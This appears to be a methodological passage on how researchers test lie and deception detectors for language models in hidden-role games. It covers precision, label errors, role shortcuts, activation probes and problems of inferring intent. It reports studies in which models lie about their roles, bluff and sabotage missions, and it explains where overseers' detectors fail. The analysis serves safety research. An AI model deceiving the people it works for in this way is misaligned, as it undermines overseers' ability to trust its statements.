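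An overseer can rely more on a detector's flags when the base rate (the share of statements that are lies) is higher. Suppose a detector catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. If 500 of 1,000 statements are lies, it flags 300 lies and 5 honest statements, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 98%. If only 50 are lies, it flags 30 lies and about 10 honest statements, and precision falls to 76%. CTRL-D was tested on messages of which 8% were lies, and its precision would be a few points lower at the 4.5% found in Diplomacy as a whole.

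Accuracy is a poor measure when lies are rare, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time in the second case. *PU-Lie* uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for lies and for honest messages. Its detector scored 0.60 on the Diplomacy messages, the best of seven. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.49, and a simple word-count classifier, one of the seven, scored 0.39. If the best detector's F1 for honest messages was about 0.95, its F1 for lies was about 0.25, not far above the 22.5% human receivers achieved.

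The experimenter next uses the validation games to choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of honest statements, such as 1%. The experimenter then applies the same threshold to the test games and reports recall and the actual false-alarm rate. AUROC needs no threshold, but it includes performance at false-alarm rates that no overseer would tolerate. If the scores of lies and honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a recall of only about 45% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

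The uncertainty depends on the number of games as well as the number of lies. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 lies, spread evenly over 20 games. Treating the lies as independent gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. But lies from the same game are often easy or hard to catch together. If the correlation within a game is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2,

and the interval widens to about 46% to 74%. In practice, the experimenter can draw whole games at random with replacement, recalculate recall for each draw and take the middle 95% of the results.

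Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, used this method on 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 language models. One judge model guessed whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager for 480 utterances and was right 60.8% of the time. The confidence interval was 56.6% to 65.1%, almost the same as if the utterances had been independent, because they were spread across 143 games. Clustering affects the interval much more when a few games supply most of the lies.

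### What label errors do to the score

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are lies and 2% of the labels are wrong in each direction.

| | Labelled lie | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually a lie | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Actually honest | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector flags exactly the 50 real lies. Of these, 49 are labelled as lies, so its precision appears to be 98%. But 68 messages in total are labelled as lies, so its recall appears to be only 49/68, or 72%. If it ranks the honest messages in random order, its AUROC appears to be about 0.86.

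Most of the damage occurs because lies are rare, so 2% of the honest messages is a large number compared with 50 lies. If half the messages were lies, the same error rate would leave precision and recall at 98% each.

A detector that copied the labeller's mistakes would score 100% on both measures and look better than the perfect detector. This could easily happen if the same language model labelled the training and test data. The experimenter should therefore have people relabel part of the test set without seeing the detector's scores.

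Checking every disagreement between the detector and the labels is also worthwhile. In the example there are 20, and the detector is right in all of them. But checking only disagreements favours the detector, because it misses any errors that the detector and the labels share. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of agreements.

The training method in *PU-Lie* accounts for lies that were not marked as lies. It treats the marked lies as reliable and all other messages as an unlabelled mixture, assuming that 5% of messages are lies. In the example, it would allow for the one lie labelled honest but would still treat all 68 lie labels as correct, including the 19 wrong ones.

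### Shortcuts

A detector takes a shortcut when it relies on something, such as the speaker's role, that correlates with lying in the data but doesn't make a statement a lie. Suppose impostors send 250 of the 1,000 messages and tell 40 of the 50 lies, and crewmates account for the rest. A detector that gives every impostor a high score and every crewmate a low one has an AUROC of 0.79, although its scores don't depend on what any message says. If impostors told all 50 lies, its AUROC would be 0.89.

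Crossing role with truth exposes this shortcut. The experimenter compares lies with truths separately for impostors and crewmates, then compares the two sides' truths with each other. The FIBS data, with its four groups of statements, allows all of these comparisons. The AUROCs in the example would be:

| Comparison | Detector that knows only roles | Perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| All lies against all truths | 0.79 | 1.00 |
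| Impostors' lies against impostors' truths | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Crewmates' lies against crewmates' truths | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Impostors' truths against crewmates' truths | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A probe may also learn to recognise an instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Researchers often train probes by telling a model to be honest in one set of prompts and deceptive in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game and found that they did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its truthful answers. When the researchers inserted responses that stated no value, and so could not be lies, the probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

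von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar problem when models played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt. Many of the probes tracked whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely the response was, more than whether it was true. Keeping the prompt the same for lies and truths is therefore as important as keeping the role the same.

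A detector can also score well by picking up on which model wrote a message or how long the message is. If one model lies more often than the others and writes longer messages, its style will predict lies. To check for this, the experimenter can calculate the AUROC separately for each model and compare messages of similar length. The experimenter can also train a baseline on only the model's name and the message length. If the baseline does nearly as well as the detector, there is little evidence that the detector recognises lies.

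Cui and colleagues found that stylistic cues can transfer poorly between models. For each model, they trained a word-based classifier to separate wolves from villagers. The classifiers averaged 95.9% accuracy on the model that supplied their training data, but only 52.7%, close to guessing, on other models. The first figure is inflated because it was measured on the training utterances, but the second is still a good reason to test a detector on more than one model.

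### Which of a wolf's cues remain

Many apparent signs of lying in Werewolf come from differences in what each role does. A Seer reports inspections, for instance, while an ordinary villager has none to report. Cui and colleagues therefore left out the special roles and compared 1,394 utterances by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers.

They used Chinese word lists to score each utterance on 12 categories, such as certainty and aggression. For each category they fitted the regression

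score = model's baseline + β × wolf + λ × length + error,

where "wolf" is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager. The coefficient β is the average difference between wolves and villagers after adjusting for the model and the length of the utterance. The researchers clustered the errors by game and corrected for testing 12 categories at once.

| Category | β, in word-list hits per 100 tokens | 95% interval |
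|---|---|---|
| References to others | +0.147 | 0.107 to 0.187 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 | 0.108 to 0.169 |
| Certainty | +0.074 | 0.020 to 0.128 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 | 0.031 to 0.113 |
| Self-reference | +0.036 | 0.021 to 0.051 |
| Aggression | −0.122 | −0.176 to −0.068 |
| Defensiveness | −0.004 | −0.032 to 0.023 |

Wolves also used somewhat more hedging, logical reasoning and words about trust, while negation and game terminology showed no clear difference. The adjustment for length is imperfect because the platform cut off speeches at 240 characters, and more than a fifth of utterances came within five characters of that limit.

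The emotional cue depends almost entirely on the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence"). Without that word, its coefficient falls from +0.139 to +0.002. The emotional word score correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how emotional the utterances were.

All these cues are weak. Emotional intensification separates wolves from villagers best, and its published effect size converts to an AUROC of about 0.57. The AUROC for certainty is about 0.52. Either cue could contribute a little to a detector, but an overseer could learn little from either about a single speech.

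Human raters found somewhat clearer differences. Three people rated 392 utterances without seeing the speakers' roles. On a scale from 0 to 3, wolves scored 0.42 higher for excessive defensive explanation and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy, after the same adjustments. These differences could be signs that a player is hiding something, but they could equally come from wolves who are telling the truth and worry that nobody will believe them.

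In another experiment, six models each wrote speeches for 200 moments from the games, once as a villager and once as a wolf trying to speak like a villager. The public conversation was the same both times, but the wolf prompt raised the certainty score of the speeches by 0.164. That prompt changed the speaker's goal as well as its role, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A detector that reads only the public text may still pick up the prompt through its effect on the wording.

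The strongest evidence of a shortcut comes from a comparison without wolves. A classifier separated the village's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both groups are on the same side. Guessing would be right about half the time, because the groups are nearly equal in size. The same type of classifier separated the whole wolf side from the whole village side with 85.7% accuracy, where always guessing "village" would be right 66% of the time. This type of classifier was therefore better at recognising roles than sides, though both accuracy figures may be too high because utterances from one game could appear in both the training and test data.

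Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether individual statements were true. Their remaining cues differ between wolves and villagers, but the study doesn't show that any of them distinguishes a wolf's lies from the same wolf's true statements.

### Detectors that read activations

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested probes on middle-layer activations from Phi-4, a small open-weight model, in Among Us games with five crewmates and two impostors. They trained several versions of the probe on data from outside the game, including one on instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. A probe trained on a separate set of contrasting examples gave the best-known result, an AUROC of 0.94 for lying in Among Us and 0.99 for deception.

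GPT-4o-mini produced the labels by scoring each step from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception, given the player's role, memory, private thoughts and action. The researchers found few scores between 3 and 7 and called the scores poorly calibrated, but judged from a manual inspection that they gave the correct yes-or-no labels. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to judge lying purely by factual correctness, so it could label a crewmate's honest mistake as a lie.

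The deception result is close to a test of role recognition, because these deception scores nearly match the role labels and each player's prompt states its role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might only detect words associated with impostors and crewmates. Scoring only the final statement doesn't remove this problem if the model has already read its role, because the activations at each word also reflect earlier text.

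The result for lying looks more promising, but roles might explain most of it too. Crewmates almost never lied in these games. Suppose they never lied and all seven players made the same number of statements. A detector that used only players' roles would then have an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the probe's, if impostors lied in two thirds of their statements, and 0.92 if they lied in half. Impostors sometimes told the truth, so the researchers could rule this explanation out by comparing impostors' lies with their truths.

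A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, with no instruction to lie, also did well in Among Us. This counts against the idea that the probes learned only to recognise such an instruction, although this probe may still have been separating the two roles in the game. Probes trained on dishonesty prompts failed on the factual questions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is because a model reading a false answer supplied by someone else isn't trying to deceive anyone. That is reasonable, but a probe that had learned only to recognise instructions would fail in the same way.

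The experiment shows that activations carry strong information about a player's role, but not that the probes find lies. A simple further test would be to replace "impostor" and "crewmate" with neutral names such as "role A" and "role B", then score the probes separately for each role.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) obtained a much cleaner label by forcing the model to answer a question about its role. They based their game on Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. They gave each model an invented record of five rounds and told it that it was the Fascist Leader. In round six, the other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. A model that answered "Liberal" contradicted a fact in its prompt.

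All 38 models lied at least once, but each had between 2 and 30 trials, and a model with more trials has more chances to lie. A model that lies 20% of the time has a 36% chance of lying at least once in two trials and an 89% chance in ten. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten trials, while leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial. The prompt also told models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results are weak evidence of whether they would lie without that encouragement.

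DeLeeuw and colleagues then tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features. Another model usually labels each feature based on the text that activates it. In Gemma 2, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most lies. Only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. The researchers also turned more than 100 features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B. With deception features fully suppressed, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, the hidden side in a version of the game without politics. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying but made the model's answers much less coherent.

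The inactive features missed many real lies, so they would make poor detectors. The secrecy feature might be useful, but nobody knows how often it would activate during an honest answer. A control could use the same transcript but make the model a Liberal, so "I am a Liberal" would be true. This would measure false alarms, but it would change the model's role as well as whether the statement is true. A full test would also need leaders who admit their role and Liberals who falsely claim to be Fascists. The study found real lies but did not show that its tools could detect either lies or roles.

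A feature may detect lies even if adjusting it doesn't stop them, since its activation can accompany a lie without causing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found something similar for roles in Among Us. One feature, labelled as promoting honesty, separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, but adjusting features didn't make impostors honest. Small adjustments had little effect, and larger ones produced nonsense.

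DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading, where activations separated responses that carried out a trade from refusals. But the most informative features concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features would differ between a trade and a refusal anyway, so the separation more likely reflects what the responses were about than whether they were deceptive.

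### Whether earlier dialogue helps

A message such as "I trust player 3" is hard to judge alone, so a detector might do better with the earlier conversation. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested this on the 20 Avalon games that Stepputtis and colleagues recorded. The test set had 2,384 messages, 18% of them labeled deceptive. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each message alone and then with all the earlier dialogue.

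| | Message alone | With earlier dialogue | Always answer "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 69.5% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Recall for lies, calculated | about 74% | about 26% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate, calculated | about 70% | about 21% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest messages that it accepts. Balanced accuracy, ordinary accuracy and the base rate together determine the last two rows. Accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points because Gemini flagged far fewer messages. Its ability to tell lies from honest messages barely changed, since it wrongly flagged many fewer honest messages but also missed far more lies.

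Even the small advantage over guessing is uncertain. If every message were independent, the 95% interval around the balanced accuracy of 52.5% would reach down to about 50%. The messages came from only 20 games, so clustering within games would probably widen the interval. The researchers also tested prompts on part of the test set and had Gemini write an example lie based on all the deceptive messages in it. Both steps could make the result better than it would be on new games.

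Gemini was compared with three smaller detectors trained on Mafia games with role labels. Most versions of these detectors gave nearly every Avalon message the same answer, and none had a balanced accuracy above 50%. The detectors failed to find lies, and their results give no reason to think that they had learned to recognise roles in a new game.

The Avalon labels also omit lies by loyal players such as Merlin, so some correct flags count as false alarms. Clay and colleagues say they struggled to label the messages accurately themselves. To find out whether earlier dialogue helps the detector, researchers would need to relabel the loyal players' lies, then compare recall with and without the dialogue at the same false-alarm rate.

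## Intent that the hidden state does not settle

A detector's scores are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them, and some labels depend on what a player intended. A game log can show that a model bet on a weak hand or misstated its role, but not whether it meant to mislead anyone, misread its cards, or simply said what a werewolf in a story would say.

### Why behaviour may not reveal intent

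Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest.
2. The most dangerous deception is strategic, meaning that a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling it therefore requires knowing what the system believes and wants.
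3. A model's behaviour and its context often fit several accounts of what it believes and wants.
4. Researchers therefore lack the examples they need.

Games give a reason to require confident labels. In the earlier example, label errors of 2% made a perfect detector appear to miss more than a quarter of the lies. An experimenter can allow for such errors if their rate is known, but has no log of intent to check labels against and find that rate.

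Whether a label has to cover intent depends on what the detector is for. An experimenter can test a lie detector on knowing falsehoods alone. Smith and colleagues think this may be a promising approach, partly because it is easier to get models to state falsehoods than to scheme. They suggest that such a detector could also catch a strategic deceiver by scoring the deceiver's answers to follow-up questions. A poker bluff asserts nothing, so the detector would need those questions to catch one.

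Games mostly remove one of the three difficulties behind the claim that behaviour fits several accounts, which is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was a rival model called Qwen, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. In a game, by contrast, the prompt "you are a werewolf" makes the model a werewolf. If the model then says "I'm a villager", it contradicts the only evidence it has about its role.

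Even in games, it is hard to tell strategy from habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs because the opponent will probably fold is acting on what they think the opponent believes. To tell the two apart, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the deceiver knows about the target and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

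Kuhn poker allows an exact version of this test. A first player who checks with J loses one chip. Bluffing with J loses two chips against an opponent who calls every bet, but against one who always folds Q and calls with K, it averages 1/2 × (+1) + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2. A strategic player should never bluff the first opponent and always bluff the second. A model that bets J equally often against both is probably following a habit. Even if it adjusts, it could be applying a memorised rule about not bluffing people who call, so the experimenter should describe the opponents in several ways, for example by listing their past hands.

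The remaining difficulty is role-play. A model may speak as a deceptive character without trying to fool anyone, and the hidden state contains no information about whether it is doing so.

| Question about the player | What the game record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim false? | the true roles, cards and moves | nothing, if the claim is specific |
| Did the player know? | what its prompt contained | whether it read the prompt correctly |
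| What did it want? | its payoff under the rules | whether it was pursuing that payoff |
| Was it trying to change a belief? | who could hear it and what they had seen | whether it would have spoken differently to someone else |
| Was it only playing a part? | whether the software assigned the role | whether it would deceive anyone outside the game |

### Weak hands and misread hands

In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven language models played 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. The researchers count a bet or raise as a bluff attempt if some shared cards are already face up and the player's estimated chance of winning is below 35%.

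Some of those bets could be mistakes. Suppose a player holds two hearts, two of the four shared cards are hearts, and one more card is to come. A flush needs five hearts, so the player has about a 20% chance of completing one (nine hearts remain among 46 unseen cards). A model that mistakes this hand for a completed flush will bet without intending to bluff.

Singla and colleagues use a judge model to separate mistakes from bluffs. They give it the cards, the bet, the estimated chance of winning and the player's written reasoning. They count a bluff as intentional if the judge decides that the reasoning shows the player knew the hand was weak.

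This should catch many misread hands, but a player can know that a hand is weak without meaning to mislead. The player with four hearts might write, "I only have a draw, but I want a bigger pot if I hit it." That player would be happy for everyone to call, yet a judge answering the current question would still label the bet an intentional bluff. A better question would be whether the player expected the bet to make an opponent fold or overestimate the hand.

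The judge also sees that the hand is weak before it reads the reasoning, which may make it more likely to treat a vague remark as a sign that the player was aware of the weakness. A program could first compare the player's claimed hand with the actual cards. Singla and colleagues already do this for a separate accuracy score, which also penalises models for mentioning cards that are neither in their hand nor on the table. Running the same check on each bluff attempt would identify the player who imagined a flush.

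The results for intent are based on little data. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1, from six bluff attempts. The judge called all six intentional, but with so few attempts the true rate could be little more than half. The researchers fully trust a score only when it is based on at least 20 attempts. They also name GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and GPT-5.4 as one of the players, although they say the judge's model family had no player in the tournament.

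Stated reasoning can confirm a plan more reliably than it can rule one out. If a model writes, "I'll bet as if I had the flush and make them fold," the experimenter has good evidence of a bluff. If it writes nothing like that, it may still have been bluffing. The models were asked for only two or three sentences, and five of the seven had a separate budget for longer reasoning, so the explanation may omit whatever decided the bet. Smith and colleagues warn that labels based on reasoning text count all unspoken deception as honest. A detector could then score well by recognising the language of a plan, and the test would not show that it missed silent deception. It seems safer to label a bet a bluff if the reasoning includes a plan, a mistake if it includes a misreading, and undetermined if it includes neither.

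### A player who wants to look guilty

Researchers who label hidden-role games usually assume that a player with a secret role wants to seem innocent. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) breaks that assumption by adding a Jester, for a total of ten players with six villagers, two werewolves and a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. The Jester wins only if the players vote to exile it, and everyone else then loses.

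Suppose Hana is the Jester and says, with deliberate nervousness, "I'm just a villager." The log shows that this is false and that her prompt stated her real role, so it is a knowing falsehood. A werewolf could say the same words hoping to be believed, but Hana hopes that nobody will believe her, so the traditional definition of a lie would exclude her remark. An overseer who notices the falsehood and votes her out has done what she wanted.

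To find out whether Hana fooled the overseer, the experimenter needs the overseer's probability for every role she might have:

| Hana's possible role | Before she speaks | After she speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Villager or Doctor | 70% | 20% |
| Werewolf | 20% | 75% |
| Jester | 10% | 5% |

The overseer has rightly stopped thinking that Hana is a villager, but has also halved the probability assigned to her true role. An experimenter who asked only "Is Hana telling the truth?" would record this as a success.

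Mittal ran 60 games with three models. The Jester won 55% of them, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. Players rated each other's statements for suspicion from 0 to 1. Jesters and werewolves both averaged about 0.65 to 0.81, while villagers and Doctors averaged 0.22 to 0.51. Voting for whoever seems most suspicious may be enough in an ordinary game. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games without a Jester, but only about 35% of comparable games with one.

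A model that read the finished transcripts named the Jester correctly 25% of the time. Mittal treats this as chance because there are four roles, and concludes that the transcripts contain no signal separating a Jester from a werewolf. But only one player in ten is the Jester. A model that called a random tenth of the players Jesters would find 10% of the real ones, so 25% could be well above chance, depending on how often the model wrongly called other players the Jester.

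The werewolves' votes show why it is risky to infer a player's goal from the rules. Werewolves lose if the village exiles the Jester, and their prompt warns them that a suspicious player may be the Jester, but GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games. If they were playing to win, they must have mistaken the Jester for a villager. They may instead have voted for the most suspicious player without any clear belief about that player's role.

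Players also labelled their own statements as deceptive or not, but those labels don't record whether the speaker wanted people to believe the statement. The lessons that models wrote for the next game's Jester, in half the games, are more informative. Imitating a werewolf came up in 71% of DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons, but in about 2% or fewer of the other two models'. This is good evidence of DeepSeek's general strategy, though it doesn't show why a Jester made any particular remark. To test a remark, the experimenter could return to the moment before it, change the prompt so that the Jester wins by surviving, and have the model speak again. If Hana still sounds nervous, she probably wasn't acting nervous to get exiled.

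### Chosen roles and assigned roles

The rules of Werewolf require some players to deceive, so a model that lies may only be following the prompt. Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem with MASK, a test of honesty. In one prompt, the model guards a secret facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also narrated its posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to fool anyone, and compare such responses to an actor's lines, which the audience knows are fiction.

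That comparison only partly fits a hidden-role game. The overseer knows that someone will lie, but not who or when. Smith and colleagues use a poker bluff as an example of strategic deception, although everyone at the table knows that bluffing is part of the game. A model playing a werewolf can likewise lie in a real attempt to fool the overseer, but that lie is much weaker evidence that the model would deceive a user who had not asked it to play.

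*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) is a game that lets models choose whether to take a deceptive role. Five players secretly choose to be Cooperators or Defectors at the start of each of three missions. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying Defectors, while Defectors earn points by sabotaging it without getting caught. The researchers searched for rewards that would make both roles worth choosing. They then wrote ten versions with the same rules but different themes, from a fantasy quest to a hospital that has to ration care.

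The table gives the share of choices in which four of the 12 models cooperated.

| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Policing | Hospital | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 100% | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 29% | 20% |

Because nobody assigned these roles, the differences are some evidence about the models' own tendencies. But the rules allow both roles and award points for both, so a model may choose to be a Defector only because it looks like a good way to play. Olson and colleagues worry that familiar games create a "magic circle" in which ordinary norms are suspended, and they hoped that realistic themes would prevent this.

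Their results give this idea some support. Across the 12 models, the average cooperation rate was 60% in the fantasy theme and 75% in eight of the others. (The ninth, about a criminal gang, reverses the usual moral roles, so Defectors appear to be the ones helping the police.) But the effect varies a lot between models. Qwen2.5 cooperated far more outside the fantasy theme, while Gemma 3 27B cooperated much less as a police officer than as an adventurer.

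Olson and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is willing to act unethically, but the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is thin. If it played each theme equally often, about nine in ten of its choices to defect came in the fantasy and criminal themes. Those choices could reflect a willingness to deceive, but they would also make sense if Claude treated the quest as a game and preferred to help the police.

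Each statement still needs its own label, because choosing to be a Defector is not itself a lie. When a judge model sorted the Defectors' successful deceptive remarks, outright falsehoods made up no more than 9% for any model. Most of the rest were attempts to influence other players or shift blame.

Asking a model whether it thought the situation was real is of limited use. Smith and colleagues found that larger, newer models generally judged MASK's prompts implausible, but they caution that a model may not have considered the question until asked. A better check would keep the incentives and remove the game. If a model sabotages a mission for points but never misreports its work in an ordinary office task with a similar reward, role-play becomes a more likely explanation for the sabotage.

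### When a model settles on a false claim

Rerunning a model from partway through its reasoning can show when a false claim became likely. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses this method in five settings, including the card game Bluff. In this version of the game, a player can choose to put down no cards, so the rules never force anyone to lie. The software labels a turn deceptive if any card played has the wrong rank.

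One of their sample prompts gives the player 4, 4, 7, 9 and 11 when the required rank is 5. The only honest move is to play nothing, but the first player to get rid of every card wins. The researchers keep the first k sentences of the model's reasoning, have the model finish the turn 50 times, and calculate

p(k) = number of deceptive turns / 50.

The sentences and counts below are invented to show how this works:

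| Sentence added to the reasoning | Deceptive turns out of 50 | p(k) |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no fives." | 20 | 40% |
| "My opponent's last challenge was wrong." | 23 | 46% |
| "I'll play the 11 and hope they pass." | 46 | 92% |

Merrill and Srivastava say that a model commits to deception when one sentence raises this rate by more than 30 percentage points. With 50 reruns before the sentence and 50 after it, the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points, so sampling noise should rarely produce an increase that large.

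In Bluff, 26% to 44% of deceptive turns contained a jump this large, depending on the model. The first such jump came, on average, 55% to 73% of the way through the reasoning. Most deceptive turns therefore had no single sentence where the model clearly committed itself.

People can often see the change too. Across all five settings, paid volunteers read reasoning that stopped just before a jump, and the majority called the outcome unclear in 74% of cases. When the text included the next sentence, the share fell to 21%.

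With the reruns, a label can therefore also record when the false claim became likely and how likely it was. A claim that appears in 46 of 50 reruns is unlikely to be a chance slip. The sentence where the likelihood jumps may also suggest a reason for the claim. "Hope they pass" refers to the opponent's reaction, which is some evidence of a strategy.

The numbers do not measure intent, because the reruns count every mismatched card regardless of its cause. In Bluff, the model chooses cards by their position in its hand. If it mistakenly writes that its third card is a 5 when that card is a 7, it might still play the 7 in nearly every rerun, and the method would record a commitment to deceive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels compare actions with the true state and do not measure intent. In another of their settings, a guide directs someone through a maze, and any direction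 off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake.

The researchers also kept only situations in which a model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, so the data exclude any situation in which it always lied. All four models were fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

The same limits apply to detectors trained on these data. Classifiers that combined attention patterns with other internal activations predicted the jumps in a setting they had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76. Classifiers that used only words reached 0.54 at best. The internal signals evidently carry over between settings, but they might partly reflect decision-making in general. Testing the classifiers on choices between two honest moves would help show whether they respond specifically to deception.

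### Counting doubtful cases

Before looking at the detector's score for a doubtful case, the experimenter should list the explanations that fit the log and decide what evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Plan to mislead | the reasoning predicts another player's mistaken belief, or the behaviour changes when that player knows more |
| Misreading | the model makes the same mistake when asked about its cards or moves outside the game |
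| Habit | the behaviour stays the same whatever the listener knows |
| Unexpected goal | the behaviour makes little sense under the stated payoff but fits another one |
| Role-play | the behaviour disappears when the same incentives appear without a game or character |

A change of plan can also explain a broken promise. Several explanations can be true at once, since a model may plan to mislead an opponent while playing a role. The evidence only needs to settle whether the label applies.

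The experimenter should set the standard of evidence in advance, for example by requiring the same result in nine of ten reruns. Cases that fall short are labeled "undetermined" for intent only, because a claim in Bluff that doesn't match the card played is still false even if nobody knows why the model played that card.

The results then need to show how much the undetermined cases matter. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 statements are deceptive, 900 are honest and 40 are undetermined. A detector flags 45 of the deceptive statements, 18 of the honest ones and 24 of the undetermined ones.

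| Treatment of the 40 undetermined statements | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 71% | 2.0% |
| Count all as deceptive | 69% | 79% | 2.0% |
| Count all as honest | 75% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Count the 24 flagged as honest and the other 16 as deceptive | 59% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Count the 24 flagged as deceptive and the other 16 as honest | 82% | 79% | 2.0% |

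Counting all the undetermined statements one way and then the other is the minimum, but it doesn't give the full range. Recall is between 69% and 75% in the first three rows, but it could be as low as 59% if the detector is wrong about every undetermined statement, or as high as 82% if it is right about all of them. If an overseer needs at least 70% of flags to be correct, this test can't show whether the detector is good enough.

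As with coverage, the experimenter should report the size of the undetermined class separately for each role and model.
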